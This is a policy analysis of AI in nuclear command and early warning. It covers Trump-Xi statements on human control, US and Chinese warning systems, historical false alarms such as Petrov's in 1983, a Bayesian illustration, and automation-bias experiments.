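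The declaration does not mention AI or human control. A clause on human control would have turned the Lima sentence into a joint commitment by the three largest nuclear powers. Its absence is only weak evidence that Washington or Beijing has abandoned the principle. Any of the three governments could have kept it out, including Russia, which had no part in the Lima statement, or nobody may have proposed it. Still, neither Trump nor Xi treated human control as essential to a statement on nuclear risk.

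Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes the declaration as symbolic. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply. The leaders announced no arms control talks, which Trump has long wanted and China has rejected because its arsenal is much smaller. The nuclear dialogue had no date, venue or agenda (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). But China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, expected the three countries to keep coordinating at working level, so the dialogue may yet give officials somewhere to discuss AI in nuclear command and control.

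Croucher also traced the declaration's nuclear sentence to Geneva in 1985, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it. The leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use, so the sentence has done little to restrain at least one government that endorsed it. The wording has still lasted 41 years, through many changes of leader, because later leaders kept choosing to repeat it. Trump and Xi passed up an obvious chance to repeat the Lima sentence.

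### What Bessent said

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is China's account of the one-on-one meeting between Trump and Xi. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own proposal and does not record Trump's reply, whereas in the Lima accounts both presidents affirmed the sentence on nuclear weapons. The Xinhua account also covers Taiwan, where Xi urged the United States to "do the right thing" and Trump said the United States does not support independence, but it connects none of this to nuclear weapons.

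Trump, according to Reuters, said that Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The next day Bessent was much more specific. In an interview with CNBC, which Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported, Bessent called it one of the main achievements of the trip that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

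- humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes;
- the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Neither the Xinhua readout nor the three-way declaration, which Xinhua printed in full, contains an agreement on military AI. The main evidence for one is therefore the account of a single official, Treasury Secretary Bessent, who is not a defense official. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, because Xi was talking about AI in general and did not mention military decisions.

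If Bessent's account is right, the agreement is wider than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional war. Major military actions would include a large drone attack on Taiwan or a missile strike on an American base, as well as any nuclear strike. The agreement could indirectly help the Lima statement, because a war between the two countries would probably begin with conventional weapons. If people control those attacks, they have a better chance of stopping before anyone considers nuclear use.

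However, the new wording is vaguer about the nuclear decision itself. The Lima sentence requires human "control", while Bessent's version requires only that a person be "involved". A system that launches automatically unless an officer vetoes it involves a human, but the Lima sentence probably forbids it. One of Bessent's descriptions seems to allow a crewless version of Perimeter, because a leader would have been involved in switching it on, but another seems to forbid it, because it would fire autonomously.

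The three descriptions also differ on early warning. If software that declares that an attack is under way has made a "military decision", the first description would require an officer to take part in that judgement, which is more than the Lima sentence requires. The other two concern actions and operations, and would not cover early warning. The first cannot be meant literally, because many warships carry guns that can shoot at incoming missiles automatically once the crew has turned them on. People react too slowly to do this themselves, and neither navy is likely to give the guns up. The narrower descriptions are probably closer to what the presidents agreed.

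Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Neither has publicly defined "major". Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, while also arguing that American laboratories had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. These positions are compatible, since a country can race to build better military software and still require a person to approve an attack.

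### Renewed words and new duties

The change of president has therefore not ended the Lima statement, but the Chinese accounts of the two summits and the Shenzhen declaration do not renew it. Bessent's remarks are the best evidence that the Trump administration accepts the principle, since an official would be unlikely to boast of human involvement in every major military action if the White House wanted to exempt nuclear weapons. They are much weaker evidence that the administration considers itself bound by Biden's agreement, because in the words Reuters quoted, Bessent presented the understanding as Trump's own achievement and did not mention Lima.

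The new commitments from 2026 are all procedural. The governments are to hold AI talks, set up an incident channel, finish a military memorandum and start a nuclear dialogue with Russia. None of these commitments requires either country to keep a person at any step between a satellite's first detection and a launch, or to disclose which steps it has automated. A president could keep all of them and still automate more of early warning.

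Trump and Xi may soon have another chance to put Bessent's version in a joint text. According to the Chinese list from September, each president planned to attend the summit the other was hosting. Trump has now been to Shenzhen, and the United States hosts the Group of 20 in Florida in December 2026.

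## AI in American and Chinese early warning and decision support

Neither the United States nor China has publicly confirmed that it uses modern machine learning to judge whether a nuclear attack is under way or to advise a leader on how to respond. The United States has put AI into intelligence work and military planning and is adding it to the cyber defences of its nuclear networks. China has built satellites and radars that may soon let it launch missiles on warning of an attack. Officials and analysts discuss far more systems than these, so this section labels each one as fielded, funded, tested or only discussed.

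### Old automation and new sensors

Computers have helped American officers watch for an attack since the 1950s, when the Air Force began building an air defence network called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. The present system still works in roughly that way, with software detecting and tracking possible missile launches and officers deciding what they mean. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the existing technology semi-automated and thinks AI could improve how it processes, verifies and presents information.

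Older warning software mostly applies rules that engineers wrote, so they can work out afterwards why it raised an alarm. A machine-learning system is trained to detect patterns in examples, and its alarms are harder to explain. There are also no real examples of a large nuclear attack to train it on. Engineers would have to use missile tests, space launches and simulations, and the system could misclassify a real attack, or a strange reflection of sunlight, that didn't resemble anything in that data.

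The Pentagon is modernising its entire nuclear command and control system, which makes AI easier to add. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice* that many of the components are analogue and that engineers are only now replacing them with digital equipment. Digital systems can share data faster but are more exposed to cyberattack. The modernisation is funded, although Hays complains that too many organisations still share responsibility for it.

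The new nuclear systems also have to work with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's project to connect the sensors and forces of all the military services. AI could enter nuclear warning indirectly through this project. For example, a regional command might buy AI software to combine satellite data for conventional missile defence. If the same data also goes to the officers who watch for nuclear attack, they may come to depend on AI that was not bought for nuclear use.

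New satellites will increase the need for automation. The main American warning satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, whose largest spacecraft orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the Earth. The Pentagon is paying for successors in similar orbits and for many smaller satellites in much lower ones, and the first low-orbit prototypes were launched in 2023. Lower satellites are better at following a hypersonic glider, which gives off less heat than a rocket and manoeuvres after its booster burns out. But each one sees a smaller area, so the network has to transfer tracking from one satellite to the next and combine many partial views. People cannot do this in the few minutes available, so it requires software, which may or may not be described as AI.

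The Federation of American Scientists expects AI to appear in early-warning sensors and decision support before other parts of nuclear command. Its *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists automation bias, invented outputs and exploitable software among the dangers. However, there is some evidence that the Pentagon is in no hurry to use AI in nuclear command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The only nuclear use they described as progressing was cybersecurity for the command network, which could help keep the president's communications working in a crisis but plays no part in judging whether missiles are on their way.

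### What Strategic Command has promised

General Cotton, who took charge of Strategic Command in December 2022, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that the command needed AI because of growing threats, cyberattacks and an overwhelming flow of sensor data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He wanted AI to give leaders more "decision space", but said "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

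In the same month, Cotton also said that superiority in AI would allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). He thought this integration would strengthen deterrence. It would also deepen entanglement, because the more closely software joins the two kinds of force, the harder it is to keep a fault or an attack in one from affecting the other.

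Cotton's written statement to the Senate on 26 March 2025, as Hays quotes it, went further than his assurance that humans would make the final decision and repeated the 2022 policy almost word for word. Strategic Command therefore still held to the broad American commitment two months after Trump took office.

The same statement is good evidence that the command had installed little AI. Cotton asked for data scientists and computing platforms, and described opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems architecture. He would be unlikely to write this if his warning centres were already running such software.

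Other officers have been less strict. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want AI to speed up decisions, help process intelligence and find secure routes for orders. They ruled out letting a machine decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, but said that people must be "in or at least on the loop". Keeping people only on the loop for a critical step would breach the 2022 policy. In a warning centre, keeping them only on the loop could mean that an assessment goes to the president unless an officer stops it.

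Admiral Richard Correll succeeded Cotton in late 2025. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll believes that the first country to use AI responsibly across sensing, analysis, planning and command "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". He wants AI developed in a way that "preserves human judgment" and reduces the risk of miscalculation. Salem's *STRATCOM* reported that, at Strategic Command's symposium in August 2026, Correll listed AI integration alongside the modernisation of nuclear command. In these remarks, Correll sets out an aim but, unlike Cotton, does not identify which steps need a person.

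The Pentagon gave a clearer answer in February 2026, when a senior defence official told the Washington Post that there is still "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", and that nobody was considering a policy of handing this decision to AI. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), the Post's article as reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, presents this as the Trump administration keeping a pledge that China, Britain and France had also made. The reply is more direct evidence of American support for the Lima principle than Bessent's interview nine months later, because the official was speaking specifically about nuclear weapons.

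But the official mentioned only the decision, and left out the actions that inform or execute it. One anonymous reply to a newspaper does not prove that the Pentagon has narrowed its policy, but it does show which part officials find easiest to repeat. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, also describes the international consensus narrowly in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). The consensus he describes covers human judgement in "the authorization or execution" of a launch, which leaves out warning.

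### Faster adoption in 2026

The Pentagon's general AI policy changed much more in 2026 than its nuclear policy did. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials an AI strategy that aimed at "military AI dominance" (Department of War, 2026, the secondary name Trump gave the Defense Department in 2025). One of the strategy's priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The project is funded, and although its stated purpose is military operations in general, the kind of tool it aims to build could one day rank nuclear options.

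Trump followed this with a memorandum on 5 June. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, bring in the most advanced models from several companies and ensure that systems in service are "robust, steerable, controllable". It also requires clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command. A president who ordered a strike on the basis of a machine's assessment would meet the accountability requirement, because it would be clear who gave the order.

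The memorandum also required the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) put the deadline at 90 days, which fell in early September. Even a strict directive might have little effect on nuclear warning. Rules about which weapons may select and attack targets would not obviously apply to a satellite ground station or a program that briefs a commander, since neither is a weapon.

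The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon office meant to keep military AI responsible had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Strategic Command has its own safety rules and engineers, so somebody may still test an AI warning system. But the staff shortage makes it less likely that anybody outside the programme would notice a tool spreading from ordinary intelligence work into nuclear assessment.

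An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how AI well outside the nuclear command system can affect a confrontation with China. An analyst at Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) retells the story from a CNN report of 18 September.

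The headline is exaggerated, since boarding a ship would not necessarily have started a war, let alone a nuclear one. But this was decision support in actual use, with a human in the loop from the beginning. In a crisis over Taiwan, a similar false report could change how a president interpreted the next ambiguous signal from a warning satellite. Neither the Lima statement nor the stricter American rules on nuclear command would cover the software that wrote the report.

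Perry World House argues that military organisations adopt AI slowly, so an agreement made now would govern systems that remain unsettled for years. This seems right for nuclear command, where new equipment takes a long time to certify. The argument is less convincing for intelligence analysis, where analysts can start using a language model as soon as their command provides one.

### Golden Dome and the question to Anthropic

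Golden Dome is Trump's plan to defend the whole United States against missiles. He ordered work on it in January 2025, and Congress provided about $25 billion that year. The order called for more satellites to track missiles and for interceptors in space that could hit a missile while its engines were still burning.

Those engines burn for only three to five minutes. The satellites need part of that time to detect the launch and the interceptor needs more to reach its target, which leaves very little for a decision. Operators would probably have to authorise the system in advance and let software choose when to fire. This would not violate the Lima statement, because the planned interceptors carry no nuclear weapons. But the network would share some sensor data with nuclear warning systems, and commanders who trusted its software to fire interceptors might also trust its warning that an attack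 was under way.

If missile defences could stop a few missiles, the president could also feel less pressure to respond before knowing whether a small attack was real. But Chinese planners have to consider an American first strike that destroys most of their missiles, followed by a defence that stops the rest. That gives them a reason to fire before the American warheads arrive, and so to depend more on early warning.

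Missile defence was also at the centre of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, posed a hypothetical to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in early December 2025. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them, because of the company's ban on use with autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

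Anthropic called that account "patently false". Its spokesman said that every version of the contract it had proposed allowed Claude to support missile defence. Three days later, the Post reported the same disagreement with different details. A defence official described an intercontinental ballistic missile and dated the meeting to January. There may have been two conversations, or one that people remembered differently. Both sides agree that they discussed missile defence, but Amodei's alleged answer remains unconfirmed.

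The episode is weak evidence about the use of AI in nuclear warning. Michael's question was about shooting missiles down, and neither report says that Claude helped detect an attack. Anthropic said the military had used its technology for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. At most, the exchange shows that a senior official was willing to imagine a commercial AI model helping to defend against a missile attack when there would be no time to consult anyone.

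The contract terms may matter more than the hypothetical. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their products for "all lawful purposes", and officials told the Post that Anthropic's main competitors had agreed to this for unclassified work. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products. No American statute forbids using AI to assess a missile warning, so a contract that allowed all lawful purposes would leave that use to Pentagon policy.

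### China's satellites, radars and silos

China has changed its warning system more visibly than the United States has. The best public description is the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). It estimates that China probably made progress towards early-warning counterstrike in 2024 and will keep refining and training for it throughout the decade. China probably added two satellites with infrared sensors in 2024 and early 2025. They belong to a series called Tongxun Jishu Shiyan, which means "communications technology test", so the name does not reveal their likely purpose.

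Detecting a missile reportedly takes 90 seconds, and alerting a command centre takes three to four minutes. If both figures count from the launch, 90 to 150 seconds pass between detection and alert. AI could save at most that much time at this stage, and would in practice save less, because transmission and any checks by officers must take up some of the interval.

An attack from the continental United States would take around 30 minutes to reach China, leaving the command centre about 26 minutes after the alert. A submarine-launched missile with half that flight time would leave 11 or 12 minutes. In that time, Chinese leaders would have to meet or talk, choose a response and send the order.

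Chinese leaders would also want the country's large ground radars to confirm a satellite warning. The Pentagon thinks these radars can probably detect missiles thousands of kilometres away, but a warhead travels about seven kilometres a second, so a radar that first detected one at 4,000 kilometres would give less than ten minutes' notice. The United States has radars in Greenland and Britain, far from the territory they protect, while China's known radars are on its own soil. A Chinese leader who insisted on radar confirmation could therefore lose more than half of the time gained from the satellites.

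China's strongest reason to want AI in early warning is probably to make satellite alerts more reliable, which would reduce the need to wait for the radars. But a leader who relied on one sensor and a program's interpretation of its data would lose much of the protection that two independent sensors provide.

In December 2024 Chinese forces also tested the launch itself, firing several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as they would have to in an early-warning counterstrike. The missiles in China's new silos use solid fuel, so crews do not have to fuel them before launch. China has fielded the satellites, radars and silos and tested rapid launch, but whether it can reliably make them work together within half an hour is much less certain.

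Corruption in China's armed forces adds to the doubt. The Pentagon report mentions malfunctioning lids on missile silos and the removal of senior Rocket Force officers, some of whom China replaced with officers from the navy and air force. In March 2024 General He Weidong, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, complained about poor equipment and false reports to the commission's leaders. A year later the authorities reportedly detained him. Xi may want automated warning because he does not trust what his officers tell him, but officers who misreport the condition of a silo could also misreport a warning system's test results.

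American and Chinese analysts explain this build-up differently. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and many in Washington see this as an attempt to match the United States. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang (2026) finds in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China's leaders have long adjusted their nuclear force to whichever adversary they considered most important. If Zhang is right, American plans such as Golden Dome will influence how quickly China wants to be able to fire, and a promise about human control will do little to change that.

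Public Chinese texts are consistent with at least a general move toward launching on warning. China's 2015 defence white paper listed strategic early warning and rapid reaction among the abilities its nuclear forces should improve. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an influential textbook from the military's Academy of Military Science, discussed launching a counterattack after confirming that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way but before they landed. The textbook is not an order to the Rocket Force, but it shows that the idea was respectable in Chinese military circles a decade before the new silos were ready.

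### What Chinese writers say about AI

The Pentagon's chapter on Chinese nuclear forces does not mention AI in warning or command. The previous edition discussed military AI more, according to SpaceNews, but focused mainly on China's growing ability to track American and allied forces from space and target them with conventional weapons. China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance and reconnaissance by the end of 2024. Machine learning can find an aircraft carrier in satellite images much more easily than it can recognise a nuclear attack, because China can collect thousands of real pictures of ships.

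In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University identified 343 AI-related contracts among Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. Some were for intelligence analysis and for command and control. China was therefore paying for military decision support years before the Lima meeting. But a purchasing record for command software may not show which forces will use it, and the most sensitive nuclear contracts are unlikely to be public.

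*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. In them, Chinese specialists doubted that China's armed forces had the data, networks and testing methods they needed, and worried about whether commanders could trust AI systems. These concerns were about military AI in general, but they apply more strongly to nuclear warning, because nobody has data from a real attack and a commander could not wait to see whether the software was right.

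Chinese authors' worries about AI are some evidence that Beijing had its own reasons to accept the Lima statement. The Chinese Communist Party has always insisted on controlling its army, so it is unlikely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. But it could still use a machine's advice without letting the machine decide. Better data and testing would also reduce several of the problems these authors describe, so those problems may delay the use of AI in early warning without ruling it out.

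### Time saved and data that people can check

The table compares the main systems by the step they affect and how they would influence a human decision. The times are rough estimates inferred from published flight and detection times.

| System | Step in the chain | Status | Effect on time | Can a person check the underlying data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US satellites and radars with existing software | Detection and assessment | Fielded | None beyond the present timetable | Yes, by comparing two kinds of sensor |
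| US AI that combines warning data | Assessment | Discussed | Saves a minute or two at most | Only if each sensor's data stays visible |
| US AI for nuclear network security | Communications | Being introduced | Little, unless the network is under attack | Specialists can, probably not during an attack |
| US language models for intelligence and planning | Warning of a crisis and conventional plans | Fielded | Saves hours or days | Yes, if the analyst goes back to the sources |
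| US AI that writes or ranks nuclear options | Options | Discussed | Could save hours on a new plan | Yes in a slow crisis, hardly in a surprise attack |
| Golden Dome interceptors in space | Interception | Funded | Little or no time for approval | Probably not before firing |
| Chinese satellites and radars | Detection and assessment | Fielded and growing | Makes launch before impact possible | Unknown |
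| Rapid Chinese silo launch | Execution | Tested | Saves minutes | Does not apply |
| Chinese AI for nuclear warning or advice | Assessment and options | Discussed at most | Saves about two minutes on a satellite alert | Unknown |

AI can save little time in detecting an attack. A satellite cannot detect a rocket before it ignites, and a radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon. Software can only shorten the processing and human work that follow. Saving two minutes out of eight would still be valuable, and Cotton's hope for more decision space is reasonable. But the president may not get those minutes. Planners could use them to wait longer for radar data, or build a procedure that depends on the faster system and leaves no time to work without it.

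How well officers can check the result depends a good deal on the display. Suppose a satellite reports 20 missiles and a radar that should be able to detect them reports none. An officer who sees both reports will suspect a fault. If the software shows only a combined figure, such as a 70 per cent chance of attack, the officer cannot see the disagreement that would have raised that suspicion. Engineers could avoid this by showing each sensor's report next to the combined assessment. The Lima statement does not require this, and the 2022 American policy may not either.

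AI would save the most time in planning, since Strategic Command now has time to prepare only a small new strike during a crisis. It could quickly draft much of a new plan, which would matter most in a regional war, when a president might ask for an option that nobody had prepared. Planners and lawyers could still check the draft, but a proper check would use up some of the time saved. In a fast-moving war, commanders would be tempted to shorten the check.

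### Two bodies of evidence

The United States and China keep different things secret. Outsiders know what American commanders have told Congress, what the law requires and roughly what the Pentagon is buying. Strategic Command does not publish what software its warning centres use, how often that software makes errors or what officers would see on their screens. In their public statements, commanders who want money for modernisation also have reason to praise AI and to reassure everyone that humans remain in charge.

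Still, several groups in the United States look for problems and sometimes publish what they find. Auditors counted the empty posts in the Pentagon's oversight office, and journalists uncovered the false report about the Chinese ship. If Strategic Command had handed the assessment of missile attacks to a machine-learning system, there is a fair chance that Congress or the press would have seen some sign of it. No such sign has appeared, which is modest evidence that it has not happened.

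Public evidence gives little indication of whether China has already put AI into its warning centres. Most of what outsiders know about its warning system comes from the Pentagon's hedged estimates, and the Pentagon has an interest in presenting China as a serious threat. Chinese journal articles show what specialists are thinking about, but those specialists may know nothing about the Rocket Force's actual systems, and people who do know are not free to publish.

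## What false alarms and experiments show about human control

The best public evidence on human control comes from past false alarms and from experiments, because both governments keep the performance of their warning software secret. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, people recognised a machine's mistake before anyone launched a missile. They could check other sensors, and because it was peacetime they had good reason to doubt that an attack was coming. Operators in a war over Taiwan could lack both advantages, and the Lima statement does not require either government to preserve them.

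### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Staff had been testing the command's computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live warning display. The same false attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran US bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an essay published with declassified documents, ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without him aboard. Press reports blamed an employee who had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

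In the headline to a later collection of documents, the National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400 and reports that NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an "attack was underway". The 2012 essay does not mention this conclusion, so the Archive's claim should be treated with some caution. If the claim is right, the officers whose job was to assess the warning believed it, at least for a while.

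The best-known story from these alarms is about Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. His military assistant, William Odom, called at three in the morning to report that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and decided to wait for confirmation. Odom called back and raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

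The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, who heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's essay dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The details may therefore be unreliable, although the few minutes available to the president are consistent with the missile flight times of the period.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD's computers regularly sent other command posts messages giving the number of missiles launched, normally 000. A faulty 46-cent chip apparently changed some of the zeros to twos, so the messages reported first 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. The same thing happened three days later, while NORAD was running its computers to find the fault. The White House's *Another False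 Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), an internal memorandum written that day, records that officers contained the second alarm at a lower level, though some crews again started their engines.

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the satellites and radars detected nothing. The faults were in the computers and messages between the sensors and the commanders, so officers could expose them by checking what the sensors were reporting. They could check several radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles, another radar in Alaska, and the computers at the sensor sites, according to a U.S. Senate report from the period.

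Extra time was sometimes more useful than another sensor. On 14 March 1980, American sensors correctly detected Soviet missiles launched from the Kuril Islands. One missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and NORAD and the Pentagon convened an emergency conference call. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the call ended five minutes later, when further tracking showed that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If procedure had required a decision within two minutes, it would have been made without the evidence that resolved the alarm.

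American officials disagreed about how reassuring these episodes were. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but argued that "human safeguards", meaning people who read the sensor data, would prevent any irreversible action. Odom was less confident, and in autumn 1979 had opposed launching land-based missiles on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, later argued that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the computer errors had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

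The record after 1980 supports the sceptics, at least about the machinery. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, blamed poor management and inadequate computers. In 1985 GAO testified that false reports had continued despite the repairs, and that the computers at NORAD and other commands did not process data identically.

### Petrov's judgement in 1983

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when the computer signalled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm instead. According to an account held by the National Security Archive, he could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the supposed missiles would have landed.

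Petrov said he made his decision partly because he thought the United States would begin a nuclear war with far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. RFE/RL reports that ground radars had still not confirmed the launches minutes later. The usual explanation for the alarm is that a satellite registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

The radars were the independent check, but Physics Today notes that they would have detected real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. Petrov therefore had to make his first judgement from what he knew about American strategy and his own equipment. This knowledge was useful because the computer did not have it, but it could also have misled him, since an attacker might fire a few missiles first to kill the leadership or blind the defences.

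It is also unclear how much Petrov controlled. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a blog post retelling his story, reports that the five-missile warning had already triggered an automatic alert to the general staff. If so, Petrov could tell his superiors that the warning was false but could not stop it from reaching them.

None of the people who identified these false alarms had the authority to order a nuclear strike. They were assessing a warning or passing it on. Unlike the American policy of 2022, the Lima statement probably does not require a person to do that work.

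These cases are a poor guide to how often people recognize false alarms. If one had led to nuclear war, few people would have survived to study it, so the record contains only successes. The alarms also came in peacetime, when it was easier to judge that they were false.

### The same alarm in peace and in war

A simple calculation shows how much peacetime helps. Suppose that an alarm is 1,000 times likelier when an attack is under way than when it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

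*odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × 1,000*

In peacetime, the chance that an attack is under way at any given moment might be one in a million. The alarm raises it to about one in a thousand, or 0.1%, so an officer who dismissed the alarm would almost certainly be right. If a war had already raised the chance to one in a hundred, the odds before the alarm would be 1 to 99. The same alarm would raise them to 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%.

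The table adds some variations. In the fourth row, a radar that would pick up 99% of real attacks has had time to detect any missiles but has detected none.

| Situation | Chance of attack before the evidence | How much likelier the evidence is under attack | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| Wartime alarm | 1 in 100 | 1,000 times | 91% |
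| Wartime alarm, with false alarms 20 times more common | 1 in 100 | 50 times | 34% |
| Wartime alarm, but the radar detects nothing | 1 in 100 | 10 times | 9% |
| Peacetime alarm from software with a tenth as many false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 times | 1% |
| Wartime alarm from the same software | 1 in 100 | 10,000 times | 99% |

In the wartime case, putting a person in the loop leaves the probability of a real attack at 91% unless that person has information the alarm does not already reflect. The silent radar lowers that probability to 9%. A human makes the decision with or without the radar report, but only a leader who sees the report has good grounds for waiting. Even at 91%, a leader who retaliated would have a 9% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

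The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the alarm is equally reliable in peace and war. It would probably be less reliable in war, because jamming, cyberattacks, damaged satellites and large numbers of conventional missiles could produce more false warnings. In the table, a twentyfold increase in false warnings reduces the chance that a warning is real to about a third. An officer would need to know roughly how much less reliable the system had become.

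Nobody can measure the figure of 1,000 directly either, because there has never been a large nuclear missile attack. Estimating the chance of attack before the alarm requires a judgement about the other side's intentions, and one in a hundred for a particular few minutes would fit only the worst moments of a war. The calculation also treats every alarm alike, although a report of five missiles is different evidence from a report of 1,400.

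Finally, the radar's errors must be independent of the satellite's. If one program processes both signals, a single error could make them appear to agree. The two countries' alarms may not be independent either. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the 1979 incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect American forces going on alert and raise their own alarm. An official could not rule it out. In a war, one side could take the other's response to a false alarm as evidence of an attack.

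### Experiments on people who receive a machine's advice

Experiments can test how often people follow a machine that is wrong, which the historical cases cannot. The largest one in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden picture of an aircraft and had to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After answering, most of them received advice that was randomly correct or incorrect, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". They could then change their answer.

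People changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. Those with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often when the picture was harder to read.

These percentages do not measure automation bias directly, because they also count people who followed correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes following correct advice from following wrong advice. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who did the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. For only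 the trials with wrong advice, the study's statistical model estimates rates of about 8% and 18%.

Kahn and colleagues also measured the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. They report it in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures are probably too high, because the number of trials analyzed almost exactly matches the number expected if the analysis included every easier trial with AI advice, even those in which the participant and the software agreed from the start. If so, participants who were right the first time and had no reason to change their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice.

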